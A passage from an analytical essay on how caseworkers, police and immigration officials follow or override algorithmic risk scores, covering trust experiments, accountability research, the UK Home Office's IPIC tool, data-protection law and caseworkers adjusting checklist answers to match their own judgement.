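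The effect on decisions is also uncertain. The researchers tested whether contradiction lowered trust, and separately whether higher trust was associated with following the advice. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following it by about 28 percent, though the interval runs from almost zero to about 62 percent. If contradiction affected decisions only by lowering trust, a 0.38-point drop would reduce those odds by about 9 percent. The total effect may well have been larger, since officers could also reject a location because they thought the other one was better.

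The design probably understated the effect of a real disagreement, because the researchers inferred what participants would favour from interviews with other officers instead of recording each participant's own first choice. Participants rated how well the advice fitted their professional judgement, and the average rating was only 0.64 standard deviations higher for matching advice than for contradicting advice. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of matching advice would be higher than one of contradicting advice only about two times in three. Some officers who received supposedly contradicting advice must therefore have agreed with it.

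Another group of participants received no recommendation, but Selten and colleagues left them out of the analysis because none of their hypotheses concerned that group. Its answers could have shown which location officers choose without advice, and therefore how many officers in the other groups had been persuaded by advice that contradicted their own choice.

An imbalance between groups could have exaggerated the gap in trust. Among officers who received no explanation, those with matching advice also reported more trust in technology generally, by less than 0.6 points on a 7-point scale. The researchers considered this difference too small to matter much and noted that the advice itself may have caused it. But the gap in trust between the same two groups was also small, at 0.53 points.

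### Trusting advice that agrees with you can be reasonable

Selten and colleagues interpret their result as confirmation bias, but it is not evidence of bias, because even an unbiased officer would trust advice more when it matches their own judgment.

Officers can be right to trust a system much less when it disagrees with them. Suppose an officer picks the better of two locations 80 percent of the time, the system does so 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 56 percent of cases and both wrong in 6 percent, so when they agree, the system is right in about 90 percent of cases (56 ÷ 62). The system alone is right in 14 percent of cases and the officer alone in 24 percent, so when they disagree, the system is right in only about 37 percent of cases (14 ÷ 38). To show bias, an experiment would therefore need to measure how accurate the officers and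 the system are, and find that officers discount contradicting advice more than their relative accuracy justifies.

This partly excuses the Douglas County teams for readily accepting scores that matched their decisions, but it does not excuse them for objecting to the missing allegation only when they disliked a score.

The calculation also shows when an official should defer to the system. If the figures were reversed, with the system right 80 percent of the time and the officer 70 percent, the system would be right in about 63 percent of their disagreements. Officials who rarely learn how their cases turned out have little way of knowing whether they or the system is right more often.

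### Whether explanations help

An official who knows why an algorithm disagrees might be able to tell whether its recommendation reflects a fact the official missed or leaves out a relevant one. In Selten and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. But the 95 percent interval runs from −0.13 to 0.40, so the data don't rule out an effect as large as the estimated effect of contradiction.

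The explanations may have contained too little information to persuade anyone. For the cash-machine robbery, officers read that the system recommended the location by the highway because robbers often flee that way. Experienced officers already knew this and had supplied the idea in the interviews. A caseworker might respond differently to a specific, checkable reason, such as that a score is high because of two earlier reports about a man who has since left the household.

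However, explanations can increase trust without improving decisions. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compares expert and lay users of a predictive-policing system, partly because some police officers have less experience than others. The experts were retired police officers, and participants received explanations as text, visuals or a hybrid of both. Hybrid explanations increased the experts' trust but did not lead to better decisions. No format helped people build appropriate trust, meaning trust that depends on whether the system deserves it. An explanation that makes officials comfortable with a poor recommendation does harm, but it would look successful if judged only by trust ratings.

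### A score can change what officials care about

A caseworker may change a decision after seeing a score even if their estimate of the danger stays the same. Suppose a caseworker thinks missing a child in serious danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. If p is the chance of serious danger, investigating is better when 4 × p is greater than 1 × (1 − p), which is when p is above 20 percent. The caseworker would not investigate a family at 15 percent.

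Now suppose a large red number on the screen makes the caseworker worry more about danger, so that missing a child at risk seems nine times as bad as investigating a family unnecessarily. The threshold for investigating drops to 10 percent, so the same family, still at 15 percent, gets an investigator. The score has changed the decision, but the weight on advice is 0 because the caseworker's estimate of the risk has not changed.

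Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how risk assessments affect people's decisions in a laboratory experiment (*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, 2021). According to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026), they found that risk assessments can systematically change how much weight people give to risk relative to other considerations. This can undermine a policy's aims even when people's predictions become more accurate.

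The finding matters for child protection because the score does not include the downsides of an investigation, such as distress to the family and time taken from other cases. The Douglas County caseworker who said "I don't feel comfortable" after seeing a score of 20 may have changed their estimate of how likely harm was, or may have become less willing to accept the same likelihood. An agency might welcome a change in its staff's estimates but object to a change in their priorities, because how to balance safety against intrusion is a matter for law and policy.

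### Which recommendations people correct

Agencies often justify keeping a person in charge by saying that they will catch the algorithm's worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova tested this with 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students and not officials. The participants read profiles of 20 American high-school students, each listing nine facts such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status, and predicted how the students had ranked in a national maths test.

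Participants could choose to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected the predictions so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentile points on the same student. Participants knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. In one condition, with 108 participants, the prediction they received became their answer. In the other, 184 participants could change the prediction first, but 40 percent of the time the researchers randomly gave them the source they had not chosen.

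Participants showed no aversion to the algorithm. Those who could not change its predictions chose it 66 percent of the time, and the rate was 7 percentage points higher among those who could. Participants who could change the predictions adjusted 63 percent of them, even though the number was already filled in and they could have left it as it was.

Participants adjusted the algorithm's predictions about as often as the human ones, but their adjustments were slightly smaller (roughly 10.5 percentile points compared with 11.4). Sele and Chugunova regard this as a form of automation bias. If so, it is mild, because it affected the size of the adjustments but not whether participants made them.

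Participants' corrections did not make the final answers more accurate. The answers were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points when participants could make changes and 17.4 when they could not, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants also adjusted the worst predictions slightly less often and by smaller amounts. They changed 60 percent of the predictions that were wrong by at least 26 points and 64 percent of the rest. The average adjustment was 9.6 points for the worst predictions and 11.3 for the others.

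The students saw the same nine facts as the model, so their results don't show that caseworkers overlook the most dangerous errors. When a model that uses those facts well is badly wrong about somebody, the facts are usually misleading, and they are likely to mislead a person too. For example, nobody could tell from the profile that a boy with ordinary ambitions and no advanced classes was excellent at maths. Caseworkers in Allegheny County, by contrast, often overrode scores because they knew something the model didn't, such as who was visiting the child. The experiment shows that a human check adds little when the human has no extra information, but it doesn't show how well officials use extra information when they have it.

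In most disagreements with scores, caseworkers probably both reinterpret records that the model already used, much as the students did, and add facts that it lacked.

### Experiments with real decisions

Researchers ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a working judge and real defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. In randomly selected cases, the judge received scores from the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on them. The tool estimates the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime.

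According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge had to choose at a first hearing between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money. A fixed formula recommended one or the other based on the scores and other information, including how much risk the county would tolerate. The judge therefore received a recommended action as well as the scores, and could clearly agree or disagree with the recommendation.

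Lee and colleagues report that the information had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge may have mostly ignored it, but changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out. If the recommendations led the judge to impose cash bail on ten people who would otherwise have gone free, and to release ten others who would otherwise have faced cash bail, the overall effect would be zero. The average effect therefore doesn't show how often the judge reconsidered.

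Lee and colleagues' own experiment took place outside government, but it was much larger, and its participants were experienced professionals making real decisions. They were admissions officers at a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. The university's algorithm scored each applicant from 1 to 10 based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two about equally accurate models, trained on slightly different past data, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw for each of 19,545 applications.

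The models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, or 14,305 people. For these applicants, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, although it would be expected to if the officers were relying on the score. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

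The estimate is less reassuring given how few of these applicants were admitted, about 4 percent when officers saw the lower score. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so showing officers the higher score could have raised an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter. Also, nearly half of the differences between the models were of a single point, which an officer could sensibly ignore.

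The experiment also couldn't identify when officers disagreed with the score, because nobody recorded what they thought of an applicant before seeing it. A low score might have contradicted one officer's opinion and confirmed another's. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have given the score little weight, or substantial weight while discounting small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, with no cut-off or recommendation. Allegheny's mandatory screen-ins put much more pressure on staff to comply.

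### What a vignette leaves out

In most of these experiments, each participant read a short description of a case and answered alone. Participants could not call the person who made the report, open an old file or ask a colleague what a cut on a child's arm might mean. Such experiments can therefore show whether people follow advice, but they give participants little opportunity to investigate it.

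Participants also had no caseload, so they would not think of closing a report partly to spare the investigators, as an Allegheny supervisor did. Selten and colleagues note that police officers often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly. They also cite a comparison of similar predictive-policing systems by Albert Meijer and colleagues, in which Dutch police treated their system as a "helping hand", while officers in Germany could not depart from their system's recommendations so easily. An experiment that gives every participant the same freedom to disagree cannot detect this difference.

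The stakes were also lower than in real casework. Sele and Chugunova's participants could lose at most 15 Swiss francs on a bad prediction, and a police officer who chose the wrong location in a survey did not affect a real robbery. No supervisor asked participants why they had rejected the advice, and no one would review their reasons after a child's death.

These omissions could make officials look either more or less independent in experiments than they are at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance on computer advice, which suggests that busy caseworkers would defer more than survey participants do. But it also cites evidence that people defer less when they expect to answer for their decisions.

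## Blame, and rules that require a written reason

Knowing that they will have to explain a decision can make people examine the evidence more carefully, but it can also make them look for the decision that will be easiest to defend. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy and cares more about how they reached the decision than about how it turned out. Few officials who disagree with an algorithm explain themselves under these conditions.

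### Asking before and asking after

An experiment that Tetlock published in 1983 shows that it matters when people learn they will have to justify a decision. Participants read the evidence in a murder case, with either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first. People who did not expect to justify their verdicts gave too much weight to whatever they read first. People who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdicts avoided this bias. But learning this only after reading made no difference, because participants had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier evidence.

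Asking people to explain themselves can do more harm once they have taken a position. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) asked participants about controversial political issues and told some of them that they would have to defend their views to another person. Participants who had not yet committed themselves thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections if they didn't know the other person's politics. If they did know, they shifted their stated views in that direction. Participants who had already committed themselves became more rigid and found more reasons why they were right. Lerner and Tetlock call this defensive bolstering, which is much the same as rationalisation.

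Douglas County's practice of deciding before opening the score therefore has a drawback. By the time a team learns it must explain closing a report with a score of 19, its members have already argued to one another that the report should be closed. During that discussion, they knew a review was possible, but not which reports would have high scores.

Override forms also give officials a good idea of what their audience wants. If an agency makes officials explain themselves only when they reject a recommendation, they can reasonably infer that it would prefer them to accept. Some Allegheny screeners believed they knew what their managers wanted, and sometimes went along with a high score to avoid being accused of not using the tool.

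### Judging the process or the result

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) studied people who had invested a company's money in a product that then did badly. Participants who expected to be evaluated on how they made their next decision were less inclined to put more money into the failing product than those who expected to be evaluated on the decision's results. Admitting a mistake does less harm to someone judged on method than to someone judged on results, who has a reason to hope that the original choice will still succeed.

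Child-protection agencies often face scrutiny after a child has been badly hurt. Suppose a team closes ten reports for equally good reasons, and a child in one of those families is later seriously harmed. Reviewers who judge by results will blame the team for closing that report and ignore the other nine. The team cannot tell beforehand which report that will be, so it can protect itself only by investigating all ten or by writing all ten notes with an inquiry in mind.

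The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, relied less on the aid's mistakes than the other students did, including those who had to answer for something else, such as how fast they responded. An agency that holds its staff strictly to account, but mostly for the number of cases they finish, could therefore do nothing to make them check a recommendation.

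More careful thinking does not always produce a better judgement either. In another experiment, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades from information that was partly useful and partly irrelevant. Participants who expected to justify their predictions relied more on the irrelevant details than other participants did, because they were trying to take everything into account. A caseworker who has to explain an override might similarly fill the note with details about the family that are irrelevant to the child's safety.

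Most participants in these experiments were students who expected a short conversation with a researcher, and nobody's career was at stake. So the results are better evidence about which conditions encourage thought than about how large the effects would be in a public office.

### When the safe choice for the official is the worse one

Officials can protect themselves through what they decide as well as what they write. Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer (2019) call a decision defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another because it protects the manager better if something goes wrong. For *C. Y. A.* ("cover your ass"), they surveyed about 950 managers in a public administration. About four in five reported making at least some defensive decisions, and on average the managers classed about a quarter of their most important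 decisions as defensive.

These managers were describing their own behaviour, and people may be reluctant to admit to defensive decisions, so the true share could be higher. The survey covered managers, not caseworkers, in one administration, and it was not about algorithms. Still, it suggests that defensive decisions are not limited to a few timid people.

A case record may not show that a decision was defensive. A caseworker who would rather close a report, but sends an investigator because the score is 20, need only write "Score 20, screen in". Caseworkers are more likely to write defensively when they override the score, because somebody may later ask why. The most defensive decisions can therefore have the shortest notes, and some long, guarded notes can come from the caseworkers who were most willing to act on their own judgement.

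An algorithm can increase the blame that falls on the person using it when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. The operator, she says, protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, responded wrongly. Public discussion focused much more on their errors than on how years of automated flying had left them poorly prepared to take over.

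A caseworker with the final say is in a similar position. If the caseworker overrides a high score and a child is hurt, a named person has rejected a warning. If the caseworker follows a recommendation that turns out badly, colleagues may be more forgiving, because most of them would have done the same. But the agency can still say that the tool only advised and a person decided. Elish builds her argument from case histories and does not measure how people apportion blame, so her work doesn't show how much safer it is to follow the algorithm. The caseworker's decision depends more on the blame they expect than on what an inquiry would eventually conclude.

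### Rejecting a recommendation in IPIC

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool shows how a form can make one answer easier to give than the other. IPIC searches the records of people who may be subject to immigration enforcement and recommends next steps for officials to consider. Unlike the child-protection tools, it applies "business rules", which include or exclude people who meet certain conditions. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and officials receive them in order of priority. The Home Office says the tool "is not trained", which presumably means that staff write the rules instead of having a computer learn them from past cases.

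According to the Home Office's training manuals, an official can accept a recommendation on "returns" (the manuals' word for deportations) with a click, but must tick reasons and write an explanation to reject it.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Its report *Automating the hostile environment*, published in October 2024, argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting the tool's recommendations. The group asks what would stop officials with heavy targets and a backlog of cases from approving them because that is less work than looking at one critically and rejecting it. It also points out that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. There may be a practical reason for this, since someone could already have acted on the acceptance, but that would make an early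 mistake more serious.

Privacy International describes an incentive but gives no figures for how often officials reject recommendations or how long they spend on them. Its article therefore does not establish that officials approve recommendations without reviewing them.

The Home Office's defence appears in *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK. The Home Office told the ICO that a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, that there are no targets for either, and that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect by itself, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system.

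Having no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations only partly answers the criticism. If an official has 40 cases to get through in a day, each written explanation leaves less time for the rest. A target for finished cases would therefore be enough to discourage rejections, even if nobody counted them.

The point about the casework system is better. If an official who accepts a recommendation then has to enter the action elsewhere, accepting may take more work overall than rejecting, and whoever enters the action has another chance to notice a mistake. How much this helps depends on whether that person looks at the case again or just copies the action across. The extra step also comes later, so an official clearing a list of recommendations may not be thinking about it when deciding whether to click to accept or write a reason for rejecting.

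The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should take up, "so as to progress that case towards some form of conclusion". It says IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and is not used for decisions to impose removal directions or bail conditions. Privacy International says the training materials refer to recommendations about returns, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit. Both accounts could be accurate if the tool suggests that an official consider returning someone and the formal decision comes later. An official who carelessly accepted that suggestion would put the person forward for enforcement without deciding the outcome.

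The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, and said that the user guides supported it. The ICO had read the parts of the guides that the Home Office wanted to keep secret. The case was about whether the Home Office could withhold those parts, and the ICO ruled that it could, because people might use the details to evade immigration controls. The ICO did not examine how officials behave when they use the tool, or rule on whether the Home Office complies with data-protection law.

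### The complaint of August 2025

Privacy International raised the data-protection question on 18 August 2025, in a complaint to the ICO about IPIC and a second Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. The second tool recommends whether a person on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or move to a device not fitted to the body, and it uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time on a tag. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* cites Home Office figures showing that officials used the tool in more than 1,700 quarterly reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day.

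In its 94-page complaint, Privacy International argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance lead officials to accept both tools' recommendations with little scrutiny. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* summarises several other claims, including that migrants receive too little information about how the Home Office uses their data and that the Home Office did not properly assess the risks. The group says only that the Home Office "may in certain cases" be making decisions by automated means alone.

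Privacy International wants the ICO to issue an enforcement notice that would stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the two tools. An earlier complaint from the group, about GPS tagging, led the ICO to find that the Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive constant tracking was. Computer Weekly's headline about the new complaint announced an investigation, but the article describes only the filing. Neither the article nor Privacy International's page reports a ruling, so the claims about IPIC remain allegations.

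### What a one-sided reason does to a decision

Requiring officials to explain only one of the possible answers can change what they decide, as a simple calculation shows. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from IPIC or any other agency.

Suppose that following a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one are equally bad, and that either mistake costs L. Writing a reason costs c in time and trouble, and only an override requires one. If the official thinks there is a chance p that the recommendation is wrong, the expected costs are

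following: p × L

overriding: (1 − p) × L + c

Overriding is the better choice for the official when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × L + c, which means when

p > 1/2 + c / (2L)

If writing the reason were no burden, the official would override whenever the recommendation was more likely wrong than right. If the burden (c) is 0.4 times the loss from a mistake (L), the official overrides only when the chance that the recommendation is wrong is above 70 percent, and so accepts one that they are 65 percent sure is wrong. If c is as large as L, the official never overrides. If accepting requires the same written reason, c applies to both choices and the threshold returns to 50 percent.

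The effect on a whole caseload can be large. Imagine 1,000 recommendations, with the official's estimates of p spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If no written reason is required, the official overrides 500. If only overrides require a reason, and c = 0.4L, the official overrides 300. The official now accepts 200 recommendations that he or she considers 50 to 70 percent likely to be wrong. If those estimates are accurate, accepting these 200 produces 120 mistakes, 40 more than overriding them would have.

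The L in the formula is the harm a mistake does to the official, through conscience, reputation and trouble with supervisors. It excludes the harm to the person concerned and to society, which the official mostly does not suffer. If nobody is likely to discover the mistake, L may be small enough for ten minutes of writing to matter. Filling in a form could then be 40 percent as burdensome to the official as a mistake about whether to deport someone.

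Blame changes the result again. Suppose a wrongful override costs the official an extra 0.5L, because there is then a record of someone who rejected the tool's advice and was wrong. The threshold becomes

p > (L + 0.5L + c) / (2L + 0.5L)

| Illustrative rule | The official overrides when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| No written reason for either answer | 50% |
| Reason for overriding only | 70% |
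| Same reason for both answers | 50% |
| Reason for overriding only, with extra blame for a wrongful override | 76% |
| Same reason for both answers, with extra blame for a wrongful override | 60% |

Equal paperwork therefore removes the effect of the paperwork and leaves the effect of unequal blame.

A 50 percent threshold is right only if both mistakes are equally bad, and often they won't be. If wrongly accepting a recommendation to deport someone is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, an official should reject it whenever the chance of error is above 20 percent. Officials may also be able to reconsider a case after rejecting a recommendation, while a wrongful deportation can be very hard to reverse. A rule that makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it pushes officials away from the threshold that those harms would justify.

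The calculation also treats p as fixed, but the usual argument for written reasons is that writing changes p. An official who starts to type "no current address" may check the file and find one. A one-sided form provides this benefit only to officials who already doubt the recommendation. Someone who accepts it without opening the file never sees the form, so the requirement applies to the wrong people if its aim is to catch careless decisions. Experiments on form design could test whether officials think harder when they must give reasons for either answer.

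### Defaults and approvals elsewhere

Allegheny County also makes one decision harder by requiring a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring report, but in this case the harms may justify the rule. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the rule applies when a report scores above 17 and involves at least one child aged 16 or under. The screener then sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice, and investigation becomes the default. If the score is below 11 and no children are under 12, a "Low Risk Protocol" notice recommends closing the report, but the screener can send an investigator without special approval. The cut-offs have changed over time.

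Overriding the tool to close a report is therefore harder than overriding it to open an investigation. If missing a child in danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, staff should override a recommendation to investigate only when they are at least 80 percent sure it is wrong. A high barrier can put that policy into practice, but it can also be higher than the policy justifies. With the same c of 0.4L, where L is now the harm from an unnecessary investigation, the threshold rises from 80 to 88 percent.

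The notices do not show the numerical score, so a screener who wants to close a report under the high-risk protocol cannot tell from the notice whether the score was 18 or 20. Knowing this would help the screener judge how strong the case for closing the report needs to be. Hiding the score might stop staff from arguing over a point or two, but it also removes information they could use to re-examine the decision.

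Some evidence suggests that the tool and its protocols influenced decisions. Before the county introduced them, the screen-in rate was 11 percentage points higher for reports involving Black children than for those involving White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by about 3 percentage points, mainly among high-risk reports, where the default applies. This is consistent with defaults and approvals affecting what staff do, but high-risk reports also have the most alarming scores, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the default from the effect of the information.

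In Pennsylvania, the county must investigate any report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. The tool still computes a score for these reports, but staff do not use it to decide whether to investigate.

Public employment services have used rules that put more pressure on caseworkers to conform. *Trustworthy AI in the Public Sector* (2024), by Alexander Berman, Karl de Fine Licht and Vanja Carlsson, examines a statistical tool that Sweden's employment agency used to help decide which job seekers should enter a programme of support from private providers. The agency expected caseworkers to follow the tool's assessment in most cases, which left them limited room to depart from it. Such an instruction makes what their audience wants even clearer to caseworkers than a form does. It also means that a caseworker who overrides the tool has to explain an exception to the agency's policy as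 well as a difference of opinion.

Poland's rules gave caseworkers more freedom. From 2014, job centres asked unemployed people a set of questions, and a computer sorted them into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Caseworkers could change the profile, but in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz reported that they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. The explanations included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis.

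Australia's home-care programme for older people, Support at Home, began in November 2025. An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of continuing support. When the programme started, assessors could not override the assigned level, even if they thought it was plainly too low. An applicant could ask for a review, but that left a frail person or their family to correct an error the assessor might have spotted on the day. An assessor who disagreed could only write the concern in the notes or reconsider the answers entered in the tool.

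### What a low override rate can and cannot show

A low override rate like Poland's does not prove that caseworkers deferred to the computer, though many of the Polish caseworkers probably did, given what they said about supervisors.

Consider two offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 20. In one office, officials examine every case, think 20 recommendations are wrong and reject all 20. In the other, they privately think 200 are wrong but reject only the 20 worst. Both offices have an override rate of 2 percent. Telling the two offices apart requires knowing how often officials disagreed with the recommendations, and case records seldom contain that information.

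Other practices can lower the rate. IPIC managers can filter the results before officials see them, which may remove many poor recommendations. Officials may also change an answer on the form until the tool produces a result they can accept, which the system will record as agreement.

A high rate of rejected recommendations does not prove careful thought, since officials might be rejecting good recommendations out of habit or dislike of the tool. A more informative test would have other officials judge a random sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendation, then compare their decisions with the original ones. Another method is to check whether officials reject bad recommendations more often than good ones. A technical fault once caused Allegheny County's tool to display some incorrect scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that screeners were less likely to follow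 those scores than correct ones, so they were not simply approving whatever the tool recommended.

The Home Office said in November 2023, in reply to the freedom-of-information request that led to the ICO's ruling, that it checks IPIC's data and business rules every year by examining a random sample. These checks may reveal faulty rules, but they would not show whether officials notice faulty recommendations unless the checkers also looked at what officials had done with them.

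### What the law requires of the person who decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, before most of these disputes began. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to face decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. An agency could try to avoid the rule by having an official click "accept", but the EU's data-protection authorities say in guidelines revised in 2018 that this is not enough. If someone routinely applies automated results without any real influence on them, the decisions are still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also advise organisations to record the degree of human involvement when they assess a system's risks.

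In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. An organisation therefore cannot show that a decision wasn't automated just by pointing out that a person took the final step. The case concerned a private company's scores, and how far the ruling applies to an official who uses a risk score as one consideration among several will depend on the facts.

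The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, and some that they use to examine asylum and visa applications. The list does not name child-protection screening. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

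These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A tool like IPIC might fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

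Neither article requires an official to write down why they accepted or overrode a recommendation. A log could show that an official accepted a recommendation within a minute of opening it, which would be useful evidence of haste, but it would not contain a reason. Article 86 gives some people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agencies will find it easier to give that explanation if officials recorded their reasons at the time, for acceptances as well as overrides.

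The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The new articles permit more automated decisions than Article 22 did, provided that people receive information about significant decisions and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. English common law imposes no general duty on officials to give reasons, though courts often require reasons when a decision has serious consequences for someone.

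Privacy International filed its complaint before the new articles took effect and relied on the older Article 22. The new articles could still affect the Home Office's future use of IPIC. The UK rules remain strict when a solely automated decision with significant effects uses especially sensitive data, such as health information, and Privacy International says that IPIC processes data on migrants' health and vulnerabilities. If the ICO found that clicking "accept" was not meaningful involvement in such a decision, the Home Office would need either the person's explicit consent or both a specific legal basis and a substantial public interest.

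## Changing the answers on the form so that the tool agrees

When caseworkers supply the answers used to calculate a score, they can remove a disagreement with the tool before anyone else sees it. A caseworker who thinks a score is too high can lower it by changing one answer on the form. The decision then matches the tool's score, so the case record contains no override, and any rule requiring a written reason for overrides does not apply.

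Caseworkers in Douglas County have little chance to change answers so that their tool agrees with them, because the tool draws its inputs from existing databases. This is much easier with checklists that caseworkers complete themselves.

### A family one point over the line

A widely used checklist of this kind is the risk assessment in the Structured Decision Making model (SDM), a set of forms from the Children's Research Center in the United States. *All Unhappy Families* (Bosk, 2015) describes how caseworkers handled SDM in two of the more than 30 states then using it. The caseworker answers one list of items about neglect and another about abuse. Each answer earns points, which the developers set by studying which families came back to the agency's attention. The list with the higher total determines whether the family's risk is low, moderate, high or intensive.

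Suppose a family's abuse total is 3, "high" begins at 5, and the caseworker completes the neglect list as follows. The points for mental health and the harmful relationship are the ones Bosk gives for one state's form. The other points and the cut-off are illustrative.

| Item on the neglect list | First answer | After one change |
|---|---|---|
| Parent has a mental health problem | 1 | 1 |
| Parent is in a harmful relationship, with several violent incidents | 2 | 2 |
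| More than three children live in the home | 1 | 1 |
| Parent currently has a substance-abuse problem | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 (high) | 4 (moderate) |

Nothing about the family has changed. If the abuse total had also been 5, changing this item would have made no difference, so a caseworker who wants a particular result needs to know the form well.

The new answer isn't necessarily false. A caseworker in Bosk's study said of this same item that some colleagues would answer yes for a parent in treatment, since treatment implies a problem, but that he would answer no for a parent who had gone voluntarily and was doing well. Both readings are defensible. But a caseworker who chooses the second reading because the total came to 5 is working backwards from the result, and would probably have kept the first reading if the total had been 4. For a parent who still drinks heavily, "no" would be false.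 The completed form looks the same in all of these cases.

### One form under opposite rules

Bosk interviewed 35 child-protection staff in what she calls State A and 31 in State B. State A's law requires caseworkers to use SDM. Once they have confirmed that maltreatment occurred, the SDM score largely decides what happens next. A low or moderate score leads to help from community services. A high score leads to compulsory supervision and puts the parent on a state register that bars people from jobs involving contact with children. An intensive score means asking a court to remove the child.

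Caseworkers in State A can raise the risk level if they justify the change in writing and a supervisor approves, but they cannot lower it. After certain events, such as a parent severely injuring a child, they must raise it to intensive.

Eleven of the 35 told Bosk that they decided first and then made the form match. One, whom she calls Matt, said that the score almost always came out as he expected, and that when it didn't, he had to "go back and fix it". Another, William, said the score conflicted with his own assessment in about 60 percent of his cases. Because these estimates differ so much, we can't tell from the interviews how many forms caseworkers altered. But the interviews are good evidence that some caseworkers did so knowingly, since people have little reason to falsely say they bend the rules at work.

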